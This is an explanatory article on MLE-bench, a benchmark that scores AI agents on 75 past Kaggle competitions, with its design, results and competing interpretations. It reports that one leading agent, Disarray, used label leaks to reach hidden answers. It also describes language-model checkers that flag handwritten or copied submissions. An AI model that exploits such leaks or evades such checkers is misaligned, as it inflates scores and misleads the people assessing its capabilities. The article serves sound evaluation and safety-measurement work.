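# What day-long and multi-day agent runs on MLE-bench can and cannot establish

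## How MLE-bench works and what an agent does in 24 hours

MLE-bench tests how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering, which involves preparing data, training predictive models and running experiments to improve them. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it write code, run it, read the output and continue without a human. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent receives a competition's description and data, a computer and usually 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. A grading program then ranks the file against the original competitors' entries.

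The main metric is the medal rate, the share of runs whose score would have earned at least a bronze medal on the competition's human leaderboard. In a contest with a thousand or more teams, the top tenth earn at least bronze; in small contests, a larger share does. The best reported medal rate rose from 17% in October 2024, when OpenAI researchers published the benchmark, to 78% in February 2026. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper on a more recent agent, calls MLE-bench the de facto evaluation protocol for agents of this kind. People disagree about what the rise in medal rate shows, and much of the disagreement comes from how the benchmark works.

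### From Kaggle competition to offline task

A Kaggle competition starts with a host, often a company or a research group, that has data and a quantity to predict. One of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, *Predicting Molecular Properties*, came from a chemistry and mathematics group at four British universities. Entrants had to predict how strongly pairs of atoms in a molecule interact magnetically. Chemists can calculate this from quantum mechanics, but it takes days or weeks per molecule. The competition closed in August 2019 and paid $30,000 in prizes.

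Entrants download training data with the correct answers and test data without them. They upload predictions for the test data, up to five times a day in many competitions, and Kaggle shows each upload's score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle also has a private leaderboard, which MLE-bench uses because, according to the MLE-bench paper, entrants sometimes overfit to the public one by tuning their models to its quirks.

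Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) chose the tasks in *MLE-bench* from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the "Community Competitions", which get less vetting, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each selected competition. A competition had to require skills that machine-learning engineers still use, state its problem without obvious gaps, and have a metric that a program can compute locally. They avoided datasets in heavy use outside Kaggle and excluded competitions for which they could not construct a reasonable new test set. They kept 75 competitions, plus seven more for developers to practise on. The tasks range from classifying images to deciphering ancient scrolls, and the original prizes totalled about $1.9 million.

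Test data were the main obstacle, because Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. For nearly all of the 75 competitions, MLE-bench therefore uses a new test set taken from the original training set. The new test set is usually 10% of that data, and the agent gets the other 90% to learn from. The New York taxi fare competition has 55 million training rows but had only 9,914 test rows, so its new test set also has 9,914. For a competition on fashion purchases, MLE-bench holds out the last seven days of sales, since the task was to predict future purchases. The scroll competition had three training samples, and one became the test set. In a few cases Kaggle had released the answers, so MLE-bench uses the original test set.

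A person's score and an agent's score usually come from different test data. Chan and colleagues compared the scores of each competition's sample submission on the old and new test sets, and they expect results to be comparable, "especially on average". That seems reasonable for competitions with thousands of test examples, but it is less reassuring when the new test set holds one scroll fragment or, as in a competition on kidney tissue, three images.

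MLE-bench grades submissions on its own machines, using rewritten scoring code and a stored snapshot of the private leaderboard for each competition. During a run, the agent can send its file to a checker any number of times. The checker reports whether the format is valid, with an error message if it is not, but gives no score. Human entrants did get scores on real test data from their daily uploads.

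### Training, validation and test data

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match known answers. A model can match those answers by memorising the examples and then do badly on new ones. Engineers therefore keep some labelled data out of training and test the model on it.

For the dog breed identification competition, Kaggle supplied 10,222 photographs labeled by breed. MLE-bench moves about a tenth of them, some 1,020, into the test set and withholds their labels, which leaves the agent with roughly 9,200. A sensible program might set aside a fifth of those as validation data, train a model on the rest, and then compute a validation score by testing the model on the photographs it set aside. The agent can compute this score at any point in the run, and has no other measure of quality for choosing between programs. The test score comes from the photographs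 with withheld labels, and the benchmark is meant to compute it only after the run.

A common refinement is five-fold cross-validation. The program divides the labelled data into five parts, trains a model five times, each time leaving out a different part for measurement, and averages the five scores. This requires about five times as much training and gives a steadier estimate.

Validation and test scores rarely agree exactly, because the validation photographs are a finite sample and some programs will score better on them by chance. An agent that tries fifty programs and keeps the one with the highest validation score is therefore selecting partly for luck.

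### Rules, machine and clock

Every run starts with the same instructions to train a model, run it on the test inputs, write the predictions to a file in a fixed place, and aim for the best possible score. The predictions must come from a model separate from the agent, so the agent may not fill in answers from its own knowledge, including labels it might have memorised. It also may not look up other people's solutions, many of which are public on Kaggle or GitHub.

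Chan and colleagues provide two tools for catching rule breaches. One gives the agent's code and logs to a language model with a short list of questions, such as whether the agent wrote the submission by hand. The other compares the agent's code with 50 leading public notebooks for the same competition and flags any similarity above 60%. Neither tool found a confirmed breach in 2024. The first flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning submissions from o1-preview, an OpenAI model, as handwritten, but human reviewers cleared all of them.

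The default machine has 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory, about 4 TB of disk and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The default time limit is 24 hours per competition, whereas human entrants often had weeks or months. One pass over all 75 competitions therefore takes 1,800 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor in use for one hour. In one such pass, o1-preview also took in 127.5 million tokens (word fragments) and produced 15 million, or about 1.7 million in and 200,000 out per competition. Chan and colleagues made at least three runs per competition in their main comparisons, a run (or seed) being one independent attempt from start to final submission. These settings are optional, but Chan and colleagues ask developers to report what they used. Some later teams have used far larger machines.

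MLE-bench also labels each competition by complexity, based on its estimate of how long an experienced engineer today would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time.

| Label | Estimated engineer time | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 2 hours | 22 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
| High | over 10 hours | 15 |

The 22 low-complexity competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, a version of the benchmark that is cheaper to run. A "sensible solution" may fall well short of a medal, so the complexity labels are only a rough guide to the work needed to get started, and a worse guide to how hard it is to do well.

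### One run, step by step

The best results in 2024 came from AIDE, a scaffold made by the company Weco AI. A scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs its code, stores its attempts and decides what to try next. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting how such agents' experiments will turn out, describes AIDE as the reference scaffold of MLE-bench and the base of most later agents. AIDE's routine is simple, and *Predicting Molecular Properties* serves as an example.

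The agent first gets the description, which includes the metric. The atom pairs fall into several types, and for each type the scoring code takes the average absolute error of the predictions, then its logarithm, and then averages over types:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\log E_1+\log E_2+\dots+\log E_T}{T}$$

*T* is the number of types of pair, and each *E* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values for one type. Lower scores are better. Because of the logarithm, a 1% cut in the error for a rare type helps as much as a 1% cut for a common one, which affects strategy. AIDE automatically adds a short preview of the data files, with details such as column names and row counts.

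AIDE then asks the language model for a draft, which consists of a brief plan and a complete Python program that carries it out. The program trains a model, prints a validation score and writes a file of predictions. AIDE runs it, and a language model reads the printed output and records whether the program failed and what score it reached. Search agents call each candidate solution a node. AIDE collects a few independent drafts this way before doing anything else.

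From then on, a fixed rule determines each step, as described in *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). If a program has crashed and its branch has repair attempts left, the model gets the program and the error message and tries to fix it. Otherwise AIDE takes the working program with the best validation score and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a different training method or an extra input feature, so that the change's effect on the score can be measured. AIDE records each new program as a child of the one it came from, so each draft becomes the root of a tree. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), which visualises AIDE's behaviour, treats a complete run as a small set of these trees with 30 programs in all.

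When time runs out, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, if *S* is the set of possible programs and *h*(*s*) the validation score of program *s*, the search is after

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in S}h(s)$$

For an error measure like the one above, the search takes the minimum instead. It compares only the programs it has tried, and these can be few because training takes up much of the day. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one program at a time gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates in 24 hours on the heavier competitions. In the 2024 experiments, a single program could run for up to nine hours. Chan and colleagues also capped the number of candidates, at 500 according to their text, although their table of settings lists 2,000 steps.

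### Tool-using scaffolds and later search agents

A more general approach than a tree of programs is to give the model a set of tools and let it decide at each step what to do, such as list the files, open one, edit a script, run it, or look at the result. Each action and its result go into the text that the model reads before its next action. Chan and colleagues tested two scaffolds of this kind. MLAB is the research agent from an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench, and OpenHands is an open-source platform for software agents.

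The scaffolds differ mostly in how they keep track of the work. In MLAB and OpenHands, the model has to manage a growing history and judge when it has finished, whereas in AIDE ordinary code does both. Each AIDE request to the model contains a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, and at most one existing program. The loop continues to request improvements until it reaches the time limit or the cap. Jiang and colleagues argue that this avoids an ever-longer prompt, which would eventually fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Chan and colleagues saw this happen to MLAB, which often filled its window by opening files thousands of lines long. MLAB and OpenHands also tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

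This discipline makes AIDE less flexible. Each candidate is a single script, and the model cannot explore the data or test a fix while writing it. Later agents have tried to keep AIDE's search while relaxing these limits. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built AIRA-dojo, a framework described in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025). It separates the rule for choosing which program to work on from the prompts used to rewrite it, so that researchers can vary one and hold the other fixed. Its successor from Meta, AIRA2, runs eight workers in parallel, each a tool-using agent with its own graphics processor, and scores their programs on validation labels that the workers cannot see.

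Hambardzumyan and colleagues print part of a run by AIRA2 on *Predicting Molecular Properties*, and it gives a fair idea of what the steps look like from inside:

1. The agent already had a good result from SchNet, a type of neural network for molecules. Since the metric averages over types of atom pair, it trained eight separate SchNet models in place of one, and the score improved.
2. Next it had the models learn a second quantity alongside the main one, the Mulliken charges, which describe how electric charge is spread over a molecule's atoms. The competition supplies these for the training molecules only. The score got worse.
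3. A greedy search would have gone back to the better program. AIRA2 picked the worse one as the next starting point, and the worker's log shows why it did not abandon the idea: training had taken 15 minutes of a possible nine hours, and the error was still falling when it stopped. The worker trained a larger model for longer, and the result was good enough for a bronze medal.
4. Finally the agent combined this program with the more efficient data preparation from another, much weaker candidate. That line of work reached silver and in the end gold.

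Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the third step a "eureka" moment. It does look like a competent engineer's diagnosis, but they chose this run because it went well, and the agent had 72 hours and eight graphics processors, each with almost six times the memory of the default one. The steps are ordinary Kaggle practice. The search agent's contribution is to run many of them and record which ones helped.

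### The results of 2024

Chan and colleagues first ran all three scaffolds with OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare them, then ran AIDE with other models. The figures after ± are standard errors, estimated from repeated runs, which give the typical size of the random error in an average.

| Scaffold | Model | Valid submission (%) | Above human median (%) | Any medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 29.4 ± 1.3 | 16.9 ± 1.1 |
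| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9 ± 1.0 | 14.4 ± 0.7 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1 ± 3.3 | 12.9 ± 2.2 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3 ± 2.6 | 6.7 ± 1.4 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0 ± 3.3 | 7.1 ± 1.7 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3 ± 2.6 | 1.9 ± 0.7 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

With GPT-4o as the model, the medal rate was 0.8% with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE, the only one of the three scaffolds built with Kaggle competitions in mind, according to the MLE-bench paper. The scaffold therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model, and a medal rate measures the two together. More time also helped somewhat, as GPT-4o with AIDE reached 11.8% when it had 100 hours.

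The table shows that GPT-4o with AIDE ended 45% of its runs without a valid submission, even though it could check its file as often as it wanted. It produced no submission in 29% of runs and an invalid one in another 16%. Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always use the checker, although the prompt encouraged them to. Some agents ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run. The agents also rarely considered how long their code would take.

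O1-preview won medals at nearly twice the rate of GPT-4o, but it also submitted valid files about 50% more often. Among valid submissions alone, about 20% of o1-preview's earned a medal, compared with about 16% of GPT-4o's. By these figures, more of o1-preview's lead came from submitting valid files more often than from building better models. This split is approximate, since the competitions on which an agent fails to submit are probably harder than the rest. With the same model, the OpenHands scaffold produced valid files about as often as AIDE but won half as many medals, so the gap between those scaffolds came from the quality of the predictions.

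Medals were also more common in low-complexity competitions. O1-preview with AIDE won a medal in 34.3% of attempts at these, compared with 8.8% at medium complexity and 10.0% at high. The high group did no worse than the medium group, which fits the suspicion that the labels track how much effort an engineer needs to get started better than they track how hard it is to win a medal.

Agents running on newer models still make invalid submissions. *MARS* (2026), which presents another search agent, includes results for several systems on what appear from the medal rates to be the 15 high-complexity competitions. AIDE made a valid submission in 55.6% of runs there with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 68.9% with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. ML-Master 2.0, a later search agent running on a DeepSeek model, reached 93.3%. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 produced a valid file in only a third of its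 runs, but two-thirds of those files won a medal.

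## Four readings of a high medal rate

Between October 2024 and February 2026, the best medal rate on OpenAI's public leaderboard for MLE-bench rose from 17.1% to 77.8%. The table below gives medal rates in percent, with standard errors for the full set, from the leaderboard as of April 2026. The newest entry at that time was from 14 February. All six agents had 24 hours per competition.

| Date | Agent | Main model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
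|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 ± 0.8 |
| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 ± 0.9 |
| Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 ± 0.9 |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 ± 0.8 |
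| Feb 2026 | Disarray | four models combined | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 ± 0.4 |

The rise in medal rates comes from both better models and better scaffolds. In May 2025 the R&D-Agent scaffold scored 22.4% with o1-preview, which had scored 17.1% with AIDE (the MLE-bench paper reports 16.9%). Baidu's Famou-Agent gained 16 points in eleven weeks without changing its model.

More than half of the gain up to January 2026 came from the medium-complexity competitions. On the 15 high-complexity ones, the leading agents stalled at 40 to 42%, or about six medals, until Disarray reached 71.1%. Disarray's makers have not released its code, and they disclosed that it uses label leaks, flaws in a task's files that reveal the hidden answers. The best result on the April leaderboard without such a disclosure is 61.3%.

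The leaderboard has since changed. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), a paper on an agent named HASTE, cites a June 2026 version that includes a newer entry, Famou-Agent 2.0 running on Gemini 3 Pro. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) puts that entry at 64.4% on all 75 competitions. The paper's own agent won 57 medals (76.0%) with 48 hours per competition, which is close to Disarray's figure. That result and the one in *Praxist* (2026) each come from one run per competition, whereas the leaderboard's maintainers recommend at least three. The agent in *ScienceFlow* won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions (72%), but this best-of-three figure is higher than its medal rate would be.

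People can accept all these numbers and still disagree about what they show.

### Medals as a measure of engineering ability

Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench to measure real progress in autonomous machine-learning engineering, and they interpret the medal rate as a measure of that progress. They argue that many of the competitions involve problems of practical value, such as predicting how quickly the RNA in a COVID-19 vaccine degrades. An agent has to start from scratch, whereas the earlier MLAgentBench supplied a simple working solution and asked for a 10% improvement. To win a medal, the agent prepares large datasets, manages long training runs and works out why a model is performing badly, all of which take up much of AI researchers' time.

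The human standard is also high. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 or more different Kaggle competitions, and it took them years. An agent that won a medal in all 75 MLE-bench competitions would reach that number in 75 days of running time.

From this they conclude that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks beyond Kaggle. They give no number for "a large fraction", but 60 or 70% would seem to qualify.

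The conclusion matters to them because of safety. If agents could do open-ended research, including improving their own training code, they might advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do. Developers could then build dangerous systems before anyone had learned to control them. Several AI companies have published frameworks that set out which capabilities they will watch for and which safeguards they will apply when a model reaches them. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for three of these: model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A benchmark is attractive for this purpose because every new model can face the same tasks and its results can be compared with those of humans.

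OpenAI has used it in system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing and safeguards of a new model. For GPT-5 it ran a subset of 30 competitions. The benchmark was still in use in September 2026, in a changed form, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). There it is one of five tests of "AI self-improvement". The other four ask a model to:

- find 41 real bugs that had cost OpenAI's researchers hours or days
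- write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speed up the training of a small language model
- improve an existing language model through further training

OpenAI introduced these tests with its previous flagship. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the models it covers reached OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion about Astra.

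The version in the Astra card, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative original tasks and replaced the rest with competitions from 2025 and 2026, including one on predicting the behaviour of cells. An agent can now submit up to three times and see its score on the test data each time, which the original rules do not allow. Each solution is scored by its percentile rank within a range of strong solutions instead of against the human leaderboard. OpenAI generates that range with a program that uses extra computation on each problem. Because the tasks, rules and scoring differ, results on this version cannot extend the series that runs from 17.1% to 77.8%.

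The medal rate seems to be of limited use in deciding whether a model is dangerous. A low score may reflect the scaffold, the program around the model, more than the model itself, although an agent that often fails to produce a valid file is unlikely to be on the verge of automating research. o1-preview gained five points from a change of scaffold, and OpenAI treats its capability results as lower bounds. OpenAI evidently doesn't regard strong performance on Kaggle problems as enough to show the capability it worries about. It describes the revised benchmark as "closer to saturation" than the original, meaning that models are nearing the top of its scale, yet it places Astra below High.

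### A test bed for search methods

Teams that build research agents often make a more modest claim, that the score shows which ways of searching for a good program work best. This only requires the score to rank methods correctly, not to measure human-like skill.

Toledo and colleagues varied the search policy, the rule for choosing the next program, separately from the prompts for rewriting programs. They found that performance depended on how the two were combined, and their best pairing raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%.

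Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that earlier comparisons of this kind relied on unreliable validation scores. A bug in a candidate program can inflate the score it prints, and the software that reads the output can miss or misread the score. Programs may also split the labelled data differently, so the search may keep a weak program because its validation examples were easy. If unreliable scores misdirect the search, a better search policy may show no benefit.

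Their remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate and every run uses the same division. For the roughly 9,200 labelled photographs in the dog breed competition, this would mean about 7,360, 920 and 920.
2. Each worker trains on the first part and hands in a program. A separate process runs the program on the second part and returns only the score.
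3. When the search ends, the system chooses its submission by the scores on the third part, which had no influence on the search.

This deprives the agent of a fifth of its training data, which competing agents were free to use. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore call their comparison with those agents conservative, at least on data. The team had eight powerful GPUs, so the comparison was not conservative on hardware.

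They also prefer percentile rank to medals. For a submission that would place *R*th among *N* entries, it is

$$P=\frac{N-R}{N-1}\times 100$$

In a competition with 1,000 entries, 100th place earns bronze with a percentile rank of 90.1, while 101st place earns nothing with a percentile rank of 90.0. A trivial change in a program can therefore decide whether it earns a medal, which adds noise to comparisons between methods. The medal rate also treats 101st place and 900th place as the same result. One team chose MLE-bench-30, the GPT-5 subset, because it has a wider range of difficulty than MLE-bench Lite. The team's agent averaged a percentile rank of 81.5 on it after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for the best competing agent.

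Li, Wu and colleagues at Baidu (2025) make a commercial version of the case in *The FM Agent*, which describes the system that scored 43.6% in October 2025. They point out that many industrial problems resemble Kaggle competitions, in that checking a proposed solution is fairly easy and finding a good one is very hard. Scheduling, delivery routing, demand forecasting and writing fast GPU code are examples. Engineers have traditionally worked through such problems by trial and error, one project at a time, and an agent that keeps a large and varied pool of candidate solutions could take over much of that work. As evidence that the method is not specific to Kaggle, they report that the same system set a new best score on a benchmark of programming-contest optimisation problems and produced GPU code that ran 2 to 20 times as fast as the output of a standard automatic compiler.

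This reading seems the hardest to reject, because even someone who thinks Kaggle has nothing to do with research could accept that it helps to compare search methods. Its weakness is that entries on the public leaderboard are hard to compare. The leaderboard lists models and running times but not hardware, so one agent may lead another because of its search, its models or its machines. Hidden Consistent Evaluation does not help with this, because only one team's agent uses it. The builders also sometimes go beyond this modest claim. Toledo and colleagues present their agents as a way to accelerate scientific progress, and Li and colleagues see promise for fundamental research.

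### Only fresh tasks support strong claims

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that no published, unchanging benchmark can give trustworthy results for today's language models. All of them worked at Kaggle, which belongs to Google, so they have an interest in competitions, but their argument does not depend on that interest.

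Thousands of papers have used the same test data without much of the overfitting that researchers long feared. When researchers collected new images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the ranking of models hardly changed. Scores on Kaggle's public leaderboards also predicted private rankings well.

Those results concerned models that learned from the supplied training data. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet, and people want to know whether it can handle a problem unlike any it has seen. Testing this requires assurance that the problem is new to the model. Sculley and colleagues doubt that anyone can give this assurance for published material. Every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test datasets. They therefore propose that researchers strictly treat an evaluation as leaked as soon as someone shares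 it online or sends it over a network to a model.

The rule would disqualify MLE-bench. Its competitions are public, many winners have explained their methods on Kaggle, and most of its "hidden" test answers come from training data that anyone could download. But the case is less simple than that of a published exam. When an agent trains a dog breed classifier, the classifier is a conventional model with a conventional test set. The doubt is about the language model that writes the training program, because its own training data may include the winners' explanations. Chan and colleagues looked for signs that such exposure had helped GPT-4o and found none, but they gave no assurance about later models.

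A live competition avoids the problem because thousands of teams attempt a new task at the same time, before anyone has published a solution. Sculley and colleagues describe three designs that go further and test entries on answers that did not exist during the competition:

- In a contest on protein function, 1,625 teams made predictions for proteins whose roles nobody had yet established. The organisers scored them months later, as laboratories published new findings.
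- For a mathematical olympiad for AI systems, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- In a contest on repairing software, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on bugs that users had reported in the meantime.

Kaggle competitions have leaked answers too. In a contest to detect extraterrestrial signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so entrants could work out the labels from the timestamps. Sculley and colleagues argue that a crowd of competitors finds such flaws quickly, and that all entrants then learn of them at the same time.

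A 2020 competition on RNA vaccines, one of the 75 in MLE-bench, has been cited as proof that contests can produce results of real value. Within four weeks, entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25%, and the winning methods also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest data. The entrants faced an unsolved problem, whereas an agent in 2026 faces one with published solutions, so a medal may not mean the same thing for both.

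An agent can also build up experience on a fixed set of tasks. HASTE, the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?*, won medals in 40.9% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions in a single pass from a cold start. It reached 77.3% over a campaign of several phases, in which it stored skills for later use. The extra 36 points may reflect general skill or familiarity with these particular problems, and testing the agent on new competitions would be the natural way to find out.

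The proposal has a major drawback. Nobody can repeat a live competition once its answers are out, and no two are equally hard, so results could not form a curve like the one from 17% to 78%. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would treat each result as a measurement at one point in time. This would be awkward for a developer that must decide within weeks whether to release a model. Adding competitions from 2025 and 2026, as OpenAI did, is a compromise. It lowers the chance that a model has trained on the solutions, but public competitions would still fail the strict rule.

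### Scorable tasks and open-ended research

Testing agents on a fresh Kaggle competition would still not answer the objection that Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) raise in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They accept that agents have become good at tasks where success is easy to verify, but not that this shows AI systems are close to automating AI research.

They argue that in research it is often unclear whether an experiment has succeeded. Researchers have to decide which ideas deserve a proper test, notice when a line of work is failing, and turn back or try something unconventional. This argument is about AI research benchmarks in general, but it applies closely to MLE-bench. Every program that AIDE writes gets a score within hours, and AIDE uses that score to choose which program to work on next. It never has to determine whether the problem is worth solving or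 the metric measures the right thing.

They expect fast progress to continue wherever success is easy to check, for example in making AI systems cheaper to run. They do not expect this to produce an explosive acceleration of AI research as a whole. Part of their reasoning is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

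$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If agents made half of all research work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Speeding up 90% of the work by the same factor would make the whole go about nine times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of AI research resembles a Kaggle competition, which we can't learn from Amdahl's law or the medal rate.

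Kapoor and colleagues' direct evidence is a study in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kapoor and colleagues call the findings tentative and note that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the work, and that they are known for being sceptical of rapid self-improvement. They recruited co-authors with other views to offset their scepticism.

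Like Kapoor and colleagues, Chan and colleagues say that Kaggle competitions have clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, that real AI research often has none of these, and that the field needs tests closer to the work of training large language models. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "open-ended" means. Chan and colleagues call a task open-ended if the agent is free to choose its method, which is true of some MLE-bench tasks. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for tasks whose results are hard to check, which excludes every task in MLE-bench. A high medal rate is direct evidence of open-ended ability under the first definition, but the second requires a further argument to connect medals with that ability.

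### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of these positions are compatible. One could use MLE-bench to compare search methods, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues do, and share the doubts of Kapoor and colleagues about research. Where the positions conflict, much depends on matters of fact:

- How good does a solution have to be to win a medal today, with a new test set and with tools that the original entrants lacked?
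- If another team ran the same agent again, how far would its medal rate move, and are the gaps between leading agents larger than that?
- When two agents have the same model, hardware and hours, how much of the difference between them remains?
- As a search grows longer, does the test score of the chosen program keep improving along with its validation score?
- How many of the 75 competitions have flaws that an agent can exploit, and how much does the medal rate fall without them? How much does it fall on competitions that opened after the model's training ended?
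- Does an agent use its 24 hours to build on what it learned earlier in the run, or would several short independent runs do as well?
- Do the agents that win more medals also do better at research when no program can score the result?

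## What a medal means, and what it hides

How good a solution has to be to win a medal depends on how many teams entered the competition. MLE-bench copies Kaggle's rules, which Chan and colleagues give as follows.

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100 to 249 | 250 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
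| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams | top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

In a competition with 90 teams, bronze medals go down to 36th place, silver to 18th and gold to 9th. With 1,200 teams, the cutoffs are 120th, 60th and 12th. The number of medals stays at 100 for competitions with 250 to 999 teams, so the share of teams that win one falls from 40% to about 10% across that range.

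The thresholds vary so that a given medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every competition, but the relative rank they require differs widely. The last bronze medal goes to 36th place in a contest with 90 teams, which beats 61% of its rivals, and to 120th place in a contest with 1,200, which beats 90%. The last gold medal in the smaller contest goes to ninth place, which also beats about 90%, so gold there requires roughly the same relative rank as bronze in the larger one. Small contests may attract a higher share of serious entrants, which would justify some of this difference. One of the 75 competitions, on recognising gestures, seems to have had only 19 entries, judging by the percentile ranks that Hambardzumyan and colleagues report for it, so seventh place would win bronze.

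Kaggle gave no medals at all in some of the 75 competitions, but MLE-bench applies the same thresholds to them.

### Comparison with the human entrants

Kaggle's highest title, Grandmaster, requires five gold medals. In 2024, o1-preview averaged seven golds per pass over MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues make this comparison but add that some of the competitions gave no medals, that the datasets and grading differ from Kaggle's, and that agents often have more recent technology than the entrants had.

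Some of the differences favour the human entrants, who had more time and saw scores on real test data. They also tended to have more training data, because MLE-bench takes most of its test sets from the original training data. In a 2013 contest on detecting whale calls, entrants had four days of recordings to train on, while agents get two. Hardware is harder to compare. Kaggle's free graphics processor has 16 GB of memory, less than the 24 GB in MLE-bench's default machine, but many entrants also used their own equipment.

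Agents benefit from newer technology, and in some competitions this probably matters more than everything else. A contest that ended in 2015 asked entrants to find where a word was missing from a sentence and fill it in. AIRA2 beat every human entry by training two copies of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, one to find the gap and the other to fill it. In a 2020 contest on labelling museum artworks, it combined two image models that came out in 2022 or later. Choosing these models and making them work takes skill, but none of them had been released when the human entrants competed.

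Two patterns in the 2024 results fit this explanation. The models won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones, although Chan and colleagues note that the later ones are often harder. By their figures, gold also made up 56% of o1-preview's medals, compared with 10% of all medals in a 1,200-team contest and 25% in a 90-team contest. An agent with the abilities of a typical human medallist would win mainly bronze and silver. Winning mostly gold suggests that in some contests the agent had much better tools than the original competitors, but label leaks could produce the same pattern, as could leaderboards on which all three medals require nearly the same score.

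Chan and colleagues reply to both concerns. They say that gold-medal and sample submissions gave results on the test sets consistent with the human leaderboards. On newer technology, they point to their complexity labels, which take the viewpoint of an engineer today and which they say may need updating as capabilities advance.

The reply on test sets is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole but less convincing for individual competitions. In the New York taxi fare competition, both versions of AIRA2 average between the 37th and 40th percentiles, whether they have 3 hours or 72. The agent may be missing something that people found, or the new test set may be harder than the one people faced. A check with sample submissions, which contain placeholder predictions, might not show whether it is harder. But a changed test set can't explain every poor result, since AIRA2 finishes around the 8th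 percentile in a competition on bias in detecting toxic comments, where MLE-bench uses the original test labels.

The complexity labels don't really answer the point about technology, because they group competitions but leave the medal thresholds where the original entrants set them. If a new library cuts what took a month in 2015 to an hour, the competition belongs in the low-complexity group, but a medal there still counts as much as any other.

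### Crowded leaderboards and hard tasks

The score needed for a medal may be very close to or very far from an average entrant's score. *MLZero* (2025), a paper on another agent for machine-learning tasks, lists the thresholds for competitions in MLE-bench Lite, and five of them show this range.

| Competition | Better score | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Human median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus in aerial photographs | higher | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9991 |
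| Toxic comments | higher | 0.9874 | 0.9867 | 0.9864 | 0.9808 |
| Bird calls | higher | 0.9353 | 0.9004 | 0.8737 | 0.8657 |
| New York taxi fares | lower | 2.8338 | 2.8819 | 2.9237 | 3.5974 |
| Dog breeds | lower | 0.0005 | 0.0054 | 0.0460 | 0.4721 |

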